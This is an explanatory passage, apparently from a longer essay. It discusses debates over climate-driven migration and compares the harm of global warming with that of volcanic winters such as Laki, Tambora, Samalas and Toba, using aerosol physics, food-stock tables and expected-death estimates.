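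In 2024, Marten Scheffer and colleagues, some of whom had developed the idea of the climate niche, wrote of an "inevitable global redistribution of people" from the global South to the North. They wanted governments to plan for it. One reason to plan is that people who move before a crisis can choose where to go and take their savings with them.

In *Climate-induced redistribution of people is not inevitable*, Boas, Sterly and colleagues (2025) object to both the forecast and its effects. They argue that models based on climate alone overpredict migration, and that models that include people's access to resources find massive international flows unlikely. One of the two such models they cite is by Benveniste, who co-wrote the paper, so this support is not fully independent.

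Boas and colleagues' stronger argument is that calling a place uninhabitable can help make it so. Officials in the Marshall Islands say that lenders and donors already hesitate to pay for ambitious protection there because they fear the money will be wasted. In Costa Rica, the government declared whole villages uninhabitable and asked families to leave. The villages lost access to public money for adaptation, and the families who stayed, which most did, now face growing risks with less help. Boas and colleagues want residents to lead decisions about whether to protect a place or leave it.

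They accept that some places will become harder to live in and that researchers should study the worst cases. They say less about the harm of waiting too long. A sea wall that protects a village for 20 years may encourage people to build behind it, and more of them will then have to leave if the sea rises past it. Residents can only weigh that risk if they get an honest forecast. But giving them one doesn't require cutting off money for people who stay, and the Costa Rican case is a strong reason to keep forecasts separate from funding decisions.

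### When a larger number is better news

In the example of 100 million exposed people, suppose that governments tighten their borders and only 5 million can leave instead of 10 million. The lower migration figure could be mistaken for good news, even though the number of trapped people rises from 10 million to 15 million. Stanford University's *4 key facts about climate change and human migration* quotes Benveniste on people whom border policies hold back: "They end up staying in areas where they’re more exposed."

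The harm people suffer from displacement depends greatly on how they move. In May 2025, a glacier collapsed onto the Swiss village of Blatten. Observers had noticed new cracks, and the authorities had moved all 300 residents to a nearby village ten days earlier. Insurance and public money will pay for much of the rebuilding, which should finish in 2029. The residents lost their homes and face years of displacement, but they are alive and have somewhere to live.

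On Kutubdia, an island in Bangladesh, the sea is eroding the coast much more slowly. According to Boas and colleagues, poor families there can either stay at risk or move to informal settlements in nearby cities that flood just as easily. They have had far more warning than the people of Blatten, but they have no insurer and little help from the government. Migration figures will leave out the families who stay, and may count those who leave as climate migrants even if they are no safer.

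## Comparing warming with volcanic winters

Volcanic winters are periods of cooling that follow very large eruptions. They begin within months and mostly end within a few years, so they are the best record of what happens when the climate changes too fast for anyone to adapt. Some people also find them reassuring, because humanity has survived every one.

### From sulphur to haze to cooling

A large explosive eruption blasts sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly 10 to 17 km up. Over the next few weeks, the gas turns into sulphuric acid, which condenses into sulphate droplets. Winds spread the droplets into a haze that cools the surface by reflecting some sunlight back to space. The haze also absorbs some of the heat rising from the surface, but after most eruptions this warming effect is much smaller than the cooling.

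The droplets sink out of the stratosphere within about one to three years, and rain then washes them out of the lower air. Nothing replaces them, so the surface warms again. By contrast, much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries.

How much an eruption cools the climate depends on how much sulphur reaches the stratosphere, which is only loosely related to the size of the explosion. Volcanologists usually rank eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which mainly measures the volume of ash and pumice. Each step up means about ten times as much material. Pinatubo in 1991 was a 6, Tambora in 1815 was a 7 and Toba, about 74,000 years ago, was an 8. Boyd and Cassidy (2026), in *Volcanoes, climate shocks, and the next global systemic-risk trigger*, report a proposal to rank eruptions by their effect on climate instead.

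### Why the largest eruptions may not cool much more

Toba may have released a hundred times as much sulphur as Pinatubo, but it cooled the world by less than a hundred times as much. When more sulphur enters the stratosphere, it forms larger droplets of sulphuric acid. A droplet with twice the radius contains eight times as much acid but blocks only four times as much light, so each tonne of sulphur blocks half as much. Larger droplets also fall faster. The droplets absorb heat from below as well, and the amount absorbed per tonne drops much less as they grow. At a radius of about two thousandths of a millimetre, the warming from this absorption cancels the cooling from reflected sunlight.

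McGraw, DallaSanta and colleagues (2024), in *Severe Global Cooling After Volcanic Super-Eruptions?*, describe this growth with a simple rule that starts from Pinatubo:

radius = 0.55 × (sulphur dioxide ÷ 18)^*k*

The radius is in thousandths of a millimetre and the sulphur dioxide in millions of tonnes. If *k* is 0, extra sulphur only makes more droplets, and if *k* is 1/3, it only makes the droplets bigger. The researchers ran a climate model for a range of eruptions and droplet sizes. The table gives the results for 2,000 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, the amount that modellers most often assume for Toba.

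| *k* | Droplet radius | Effect on global temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | About 11 °C of cooling |
| 1/5 | 1.41 | Strong cooling |
| 1/4 | 1.79 | Moderate cooling |
| 1/3 | 2.64 | Up to about 2 °C of warming |

Nobody has measured the droplets from an eruption larger than Pinatubo, so McGraw and colleagues estimated *k* from the 1257 eruption of Samalas in Indonesia. They simulated it with four droplet sizes and compared the simulated cooling with tree rings, which are narrower or less dense after cold summers. The two larger sizes, for which *k* is 1/4 and 1/3, fitted best. They extended this result to bigger eruptions and estimate that volcanic cooling is unlikely to exceed 1.5 °C worldwide, however much sulphur a volcano releases.

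That limit depends on tree-ring data, and some researchers think tree rings understate the coldest summers. If they do, the real droplets were smaller and the limit is higher. Other simulations support the idea of a limit. *Radiative forcing by super-volcano eruptions* (2024) finds that both the peak forcing and the peak cooling level off for the largest eruptions. Raiter, McGraw and Polvani (2026) find in *Non‐linear and distinct responses of temperature and precipitation to volcanic eruptions* that cooling stops growing at 40 million tonnes of sulphur. Tambora released about 30 million, so by that result it was already close to the maximum. Two of these three researchers also worked on the 1.5 °C estimate, so the two findings are not fully independent.

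In simulations by Raiter and colleagues, global rainfall kept decreasing as eruptions got larger, up to the largest they tried, which released 160 million tonnes of sulphur. A limit on how much eruptions can cool the world therefore doesn't limit the harm they can do.

### Laki, 1783

Laki, in Iceland, poured lava and gas out of a long fissure for eight months from June 1783. Europe and North America cooled by about 1 °C over the next two or three years, although some researchers attribute the very cold winter of 1783–84 mostly to natural swings in the winds.

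Fluorine from the 1783 Laki eruption poisoned Iceland's grass, and most of the island's sheep and about half its cattle died. Hunger and disease then killed roughly 9,000 people, about a fifth of the population, while the lava killed hardly anyone. Many families left their farms to look for food on the coast, but few could leave the island. England had about 20,000 more deaths than usual in the year after the eruption, probably from both polluted air and cold. The Nile flood was low in 1783 and 1784, and famine killed or drove away perhaps a sixth of Egypt's people.

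### Tambora, 1815

Tambora, on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, erupted in April 1815 and put about 60 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. Tree rings show about 1 °C of summer cooling over northern land for one to three years after eruptions this large, according to *Do Climate Models Support Claims of Volcanic Global Catastrophes?* (McGraw and Polvani, 2025). Some tree-ring records show only half a degree. The highest tree-ring estimate is 1.7 °C, but about 1 °C of that cooling was already present before Tambora erupted, probably left over from an eruption in 1809. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply during a nuclear winter catastrophe* cites an estimate of 1.9 °C of cooling over the world's land in 1816.

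The eruption killed 10,000 to 11,000 people directly. Ash buried the fields, and hunger and disease killed another 49,000 to 90,000 on Sumbawa and the neighbouring islands of Lombok and Bali. Perhaps 36,000 people fled Sumbawa. *The amplifying influence of increased ocean stratification on a future year without a summer* gives a worldwide toll of up to 105,000, but deaths on these three islands could account for nearly all of it.

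In 1816, the "year without a summer", snow fell in New England in June and harvests failed in much of western Europe. Grain prices rose sharply, and hunger and typhus killed tens of thousands in Ireland alone. Thousands of New England farmers moved west to Ohio and beyond, and tens of thousands of people left south-west Germany for Russia or North America.

It is unclear how much of this the volcano caused. Europe had just come out of more than 20 years of war, with empty treasuries and many soldiers out of work. Historians have also blamed Tambora for a drought in Bengal that supposedly started the first cholera pandemic, but McGraw and Polvani point out that weather records from the time show no abnormal monsoon. They think many such claims depend on climate models that exaggerate volcanic cooling and the resulting changes in rainfall.

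### When eruptions come in clusters

Two large eruptions in 536 and 540 cooled the climate for longer than Tambora did. European summers were roughly 1.5 to 2.5 °C colder after each one and stayed cold for most of the next decade. People have stored food when a cold summer follows a good harvest, but after several cold summers in a row they may have eaten their seed and slaughtered their animals. Boyd and Cassidy estimate that a single eruption disrupts societies for 2 to 4 years and a cluster of eruptions for 7 to 15 years.

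Nobody knows how many people the two eruptions killed. Irish and Chinese chronicles record famine. Archaeologists have found many abandoned farms in Scandinavia, and some think up to half the people there died or left. Bubonic plague reached the Mediterranean in 541 and killed far more people there than hunger did, so total deaths are a poor guide to the harm from cold. Deaths near the volcanoes are also unknown, because researchers still disagree about which volcanoes erupted.

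Samalas released about twice as much sulphur as Tambora. Archaeologists in London have found mass graves with more than 10,000 skeletons from around 1258, and a monk of the time described large numbers of poor people dying of hunger. Newhall, Self and Robock think the eruption made these famines worse but did not cause all of them, because some began earlier (*Anticipating future Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI) 7 eruptions and their chilling impacts*). They also think it set off the Little Ice Age, several centuries in which the world was about 0.5 °C cooler. In their view, sea ice and the ocean prolonged the cooling after the haze had gone. Other researchers attribute more of this cooling to the sun.

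### Toba and the human population

Toba cooled the world by more than 8 °C in some models and by 2–4 °C in others. If McGraw and colleagues are right, the cooling was at most about 1.5 °C. In simulations, most of the cooling ends within several years and the other effects within a few decades. No one has estimated the deaths or any migration.

In the 1990s, some researchers proposed that the Toba eruption almost wiped out humanity. Their main evidence was the genetic similarity of living people, which suggests that their ancestors once numbered only 3,000 to 10,000. The timing of this low seemed to match the eruption. The eruption was also enormous, and its ash fell across the whole of India.

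The evidence against a collapse is stronger. Archaeologists have found that people lived at sites in northern India and South Africa both before and after the ash fell. Sediments from Lake Malawi, in East Africa, show little change in the lake's life, and local cooling of more than 4 °C would probably have killed off some species. Ice cores contain no sharp cooling that researchers can confidently attribute to Toba. The low genetic diversity could also have arisen because small groups left Africa and spread across the world, each carrying only part of the existing variety. McGraw and colleagues warn that a handful of sites can't settle what happened worldwide, since their model gives very different changes even within southern Africa. Still, near-extinction should have left some trace at places like these, and researchers haven't found one.

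Even if it were certain that humanity came through Toba easily, such eruptions could still do great harm. People can only study past disasters that left survivors. If an eruption today killed 5% of the world's people, about 400 million would die, far more than in any war or famine on record. Yet most towns would still have inhabitants, and an archaeologist 74,000 years from now might find no break in human settlement. Iceland lost a fifth of its people after Laki, and although it is now one of the richest countries in the world, its recovery did not help those who starved.

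### The chance of another Tambora

Newhall and colleagues find that VEI 7 eruptions happen once or twice every thousand years, and probably closer to twice, since erosion has removed the traces of some. In *Huge volcanic eruptions*, Cassidy and Mani (2022) argue that it is time to prepare for one. According to the University of Birmingham, Mani puts the chance of such an eruption in the next hundred years at one in six. That is about one in 550 each year, and about one in eight by 2100.

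Larger eruptions are much rarer. In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues estimate that an eruption in Toba's size class happens about once every 17,000 years (range 5,200 to 48,000), or roughly a 0.6% chance per century (range 0.2 to 2%). For smaller eruptions, Boyd and Cassidy report a 70% chance of Pinatubo-scale cooling before 2100.

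These odds are less certain for cooling than for explosions. The 43 BC eruption of Okmok in Alaska was only a VEI 6 but released more sulphur than Tambora, and it coincided with famine in Italy and Egypt. Planners who watch only for a giant tropical explosion may miss a smaller northern one that does as much damage to harvests.

Climate projections normally leave out the risk of volcanic eruptions. Carbon Brief's *Investigating how volcanic eruptions can affect climate projections* describes 1,000 simulated futures with eruptions at random times. In these simulations, eruptions could account for more than a third of the total uncertainty in global temperature. A forecast of smooth warming can therefore miss several very cold years even if it correctly predicts the effect of greenhouse gases.

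### What an eruption would do to harvests

Lynam (2025), in *Global Systemic Climate Shocks and Their Impacts on the International Food System*, simulated a Tambora-scale eruption in the modern world. Maize and rice had the largest losses in the simulation. Yields of maize, wheat and soybeans rose slightly in North America and Europe, especially between 30 and 40° north, but rice-growing regions in the tropics and East Asia had large losses. If countries there stopped exporting food, much of the harm would fall on Africa, which depends heavily on imports.

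A larger eruption could disrupt the monsoon. *Modelling compounding global climate extremes following the Mazama eruption of Crater Lake* (van Dijk, Riede and colleagues, 2026) simulates an eruption in Oregon about 7,600 years ago that released more than five times as much sulphur as Tambora. In the simulation, the world cooled by 1.1 °C at the peak and took about seven years to recover. The tropical rain belt moved south, the summer monsoon failed in India, and plant growth in the Northern Hemisphere fell by up to 10%. The paper gives a 1 to 3% chance of a sulphur release this large by 2100.

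McGraw and Polvani are more sceptical about changes in rainfall. In their simulation that matches the tree rings, Samalas only doubled the area of land with exceptionally wet or dry weather, for a season or two, and rainfall in most regions stayed within its normal range. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Samalas released well under half as much sulphur and lies in the tropics, while a northern eruption cools one hemisphere more than the other and pushes the rain belt away from the cooler hemisphere. But van Dijk and colleagues used a single climate model, and models differ in where they predict rain and drought after an eruption.

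Whether a bad harvest becomes a famine depends partly on how much grain is in store. In recent years the world has used about 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year and ended each season with about 0.9 billion tonnes in stock, or nearly a third of a year's use. China holds around half of this stock and might not sell it. The table compares world stocks with three possible losses. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* defines a global food catastrophe as a loss of 5 to 10% or more for several years, and the first two losses in the table are in that range.

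| Loss of world harvest | Total shortfall, billion tonnes | Share of all stocks | Share of stocks outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for 2 years | 0.3 | A third | Two thirds |
| 10% for 3 years | 0.9 | All | Twice as much |
| 20% for 3 years | 1.8 | Twice as much | Four times as much |

Boyd and Cassidy report that world maize production fell by 9% after the much smaller eruption of Pinatubo, though an El Niño may have caused part of the drop.

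Besides stocks, people could draw on the grain that farmers feed to animals, which is more than a third of the world's cereals. In principle, eating that grain would get people through even the worst case in the table, but in practice who gets to eat depends on prices. *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi year productivity shock* finds that high prices would soften a long harvest failure by encouraging people to grow more, store more and waste less. Even so, the price rises would be large in every scenario. In Lynam's model, maize prices swing up to five times as much when stocks are low as when they are high.

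Warming is projected to reduce crop yields by 8% by 2050, or about a third of a percent a year. An eruption could reduce them by as much as 8% in a single season.

### Warming and a Tambora on one scale

The next table compares warming under current policies with an eruption like Tambora.

| | Warming | Tambora-scale eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.2 to 0.3 °C per decade | About 1 °C in a year or so |
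| Size | About 1.5 °C more by 2100 | 0.5 to 1.9 °C over land |
| Duration | Centuries | 1 to 3 years |
| Direction | Hotter, with more rain worldwide but less in some regions | Colder, with less rain worldwide but more in some regions |
| Warning | Decades | Days to months near the volcano, up to a year for distant harvests |
| Reversibility | Very slow, even without further emissions | Temperature recovers by itself |
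| Who is hit hardest | Poor people in hot countries | People near the volcano, and poor people who buy food |

Land is now warming by about 0.4 °C per decade, so the cooling after Tambora was about 25 times as fast. People can hardly adapt to such fast cooling. With an adjustment lag of 30 years, they might close a thirtieth each year of the gap between the climate they are adapted to and the new one. They would have closed less than 7% of that gap when a two-year cooling ended and the old climate returned.

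Governments could still prepare for a volcanic winter. Tambora erupted in April 1815, and the worst harvests came in 1816. Today, satellites would measure the sulphur within days, and governments would have most of a year to buy grain, change what farmers plant and persuade each other not to ban exports. In the 1690s, cold summers ruined harvests in Scotland, Finland and Norway, but Boyd and Cassidy report that imported grain seems to have reduced deaths in Norway. People near the volcano would have much less time. Newhall and colleagues find that 20 to 30 million people live within 100 km of some of the volcanoes in Indonesia and the Philippines that might produce the next VEI 7 eruption.

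Slow warming is easier to adapt to, but its losses accumulate. In the earlier model, in which the yearly loss is *k* times the square of the gap, an eruption that makes two years 1 °C colder than expected causes a loss of about 2*k*. One degree of warming at today's rate causes a loss of 24*k*, spread over 37 years. Warming therefore does less harm per year than the eruption but more in total, even before counting the equilibrium loss from the hotter climate.

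This calculation wrongly treats a degree of cooling and a degree of warming as equally harmful. A fall of 1 °C would return the world to about the temperature of the late 1980s, when farmers managed well. But those farmers had crops suited to that climate and more sunlight than they would have had after a large eruption, because volcanic haze dims the sun as well as cooling the air. The effect also depends on the place. In Canada, a degree of cooling can bring a killing frost in June, while a degree of warming can lengthen the growing season. In Pakistan, cooling can reduce heat deaths, and warming can make outdoor work more dangerous. McGraw and Polvani suggest that a brief cooling of 1 °C probably threatened past societies more than it would threaten a world that has warmed by 1.5 °C.

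On the other hand, Boyd and Cassidy describe modelling in which a Pinatubo-sized eruption cools the surface more in a warmer climate, partly because the plume rises to a different height and the ocean mixes less heat upwards. Greenhouse gases would also keep accumulating beneath the haze. When the haze cleared, the temperature would return to its rising trend within a few years, far faster than the warming people had been adapting to.

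### Expected deaths per year

The usual way to compare a rare disaster with a steady harm is to multiply:

expected deaths per year = yearly probability × deaths per event

The sourced estimates of deaths per eruption differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The lowest, about 60,000, is Tambora's toll near the volcano. The highest comes from *Volcanic winters have happened before*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its model gives a 1-in-500 yearly chance of at least 1 °C of cooling over land and an average of 200,000 deaths a year, which implies 100 million deaths per event. The table's middle case is the higher estimate of Tambora's toll, 105,000, multiplied by eight because the world has about eight times as many people as in 1815.

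| Assumption | Yearly probability | Deaths per eruption | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tambora's local toll, unchanged | 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | 60 |
| Tambora's higher toll, scaled to today's population | 1 in 550 | 840,000 | About 1,500 |
| The forum model | 1 in 500 | 100 million | 200,000 |

The probabilities differ only by a factor of two, so almost all of the disagreement is about how many people would starve. The lower two figures are probably too low, because they leave out most of the people who died in Europe and Asia. The top figure is also open to doubt. Its author calls the model crude, and most of the deaths it estimates come from eruptions that cool the land by 1 to 4 °C. The estimate would be much lower if governments and markets prevented famine after those eruptions. The model also assumes no upper limit on cooling. McGraw and colleagues dispute that assumption,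 but a limit would matter less because the most extreme eruptions contribute little to the total.

Under most assumptions, warming kills more people on average than volcanic eruptions do. The projected 430,000 additional temperature-related deaths a year by 2050 are about twice the forum model's figure for eruptions and nearly 300 times the middle estimate. If the chance of an eruption is 1 in 550 each year, it would have to kill about 240 million people, or 3% of humanity, to match warming's average yearly deaths.

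The ranking could reverse, because projections of temperature deaths are so uncertain. If the true figure for 2050 were 100,000 a year and the forum model were right, eruptions would be twice as deadly as warming. The warming figure also includes only deaths from heat and cold, while nearly all the deaths in the forum model come from hunger. Adding deaths from hunger, floods and storms to the warming figure would probably put it further above the figure for eruptions, but nobody has an equally careful estimate of those deaths.

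### Expected harm and worst-case harm

In the forum model, almost every year has hardly any deaths from eruptions, and the average of 200,000 a year comes from rare eruptions that each kill 100 million people within a few years. If warming killed 430,000 people every year until 2100, the total would be about 32 million, compared with an expected total of about 15 million from eruptions. But there is a 14% chance of at least one such eruption in that time, and it would kill three times as many people as warming would over the whole period.

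A government that wants to save the most lives in an average year should therefore usually focus more on warming. One that wants to avoid losing a tenth of its people in a single famine might spend its next million on grain stores. Both choices can be sensible, because a health service can plan for a steady number of heat deaths but would collapse if they all came at once.

In a worst-case scenario for warming, with a rise of 4.5 °C in 2100, the projected 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people would mean 7.3 million deaths a year in a world of 10 billion. Fourteen years at that rate would kill as many people as the eruption in the forum model, and the heat would last, unlike the cold after an eruption. The emissions needed for that much warming have become implausible, but the projection leaves out famine and any collapse of the Atlantic circulation, so it isn't an upper limit.
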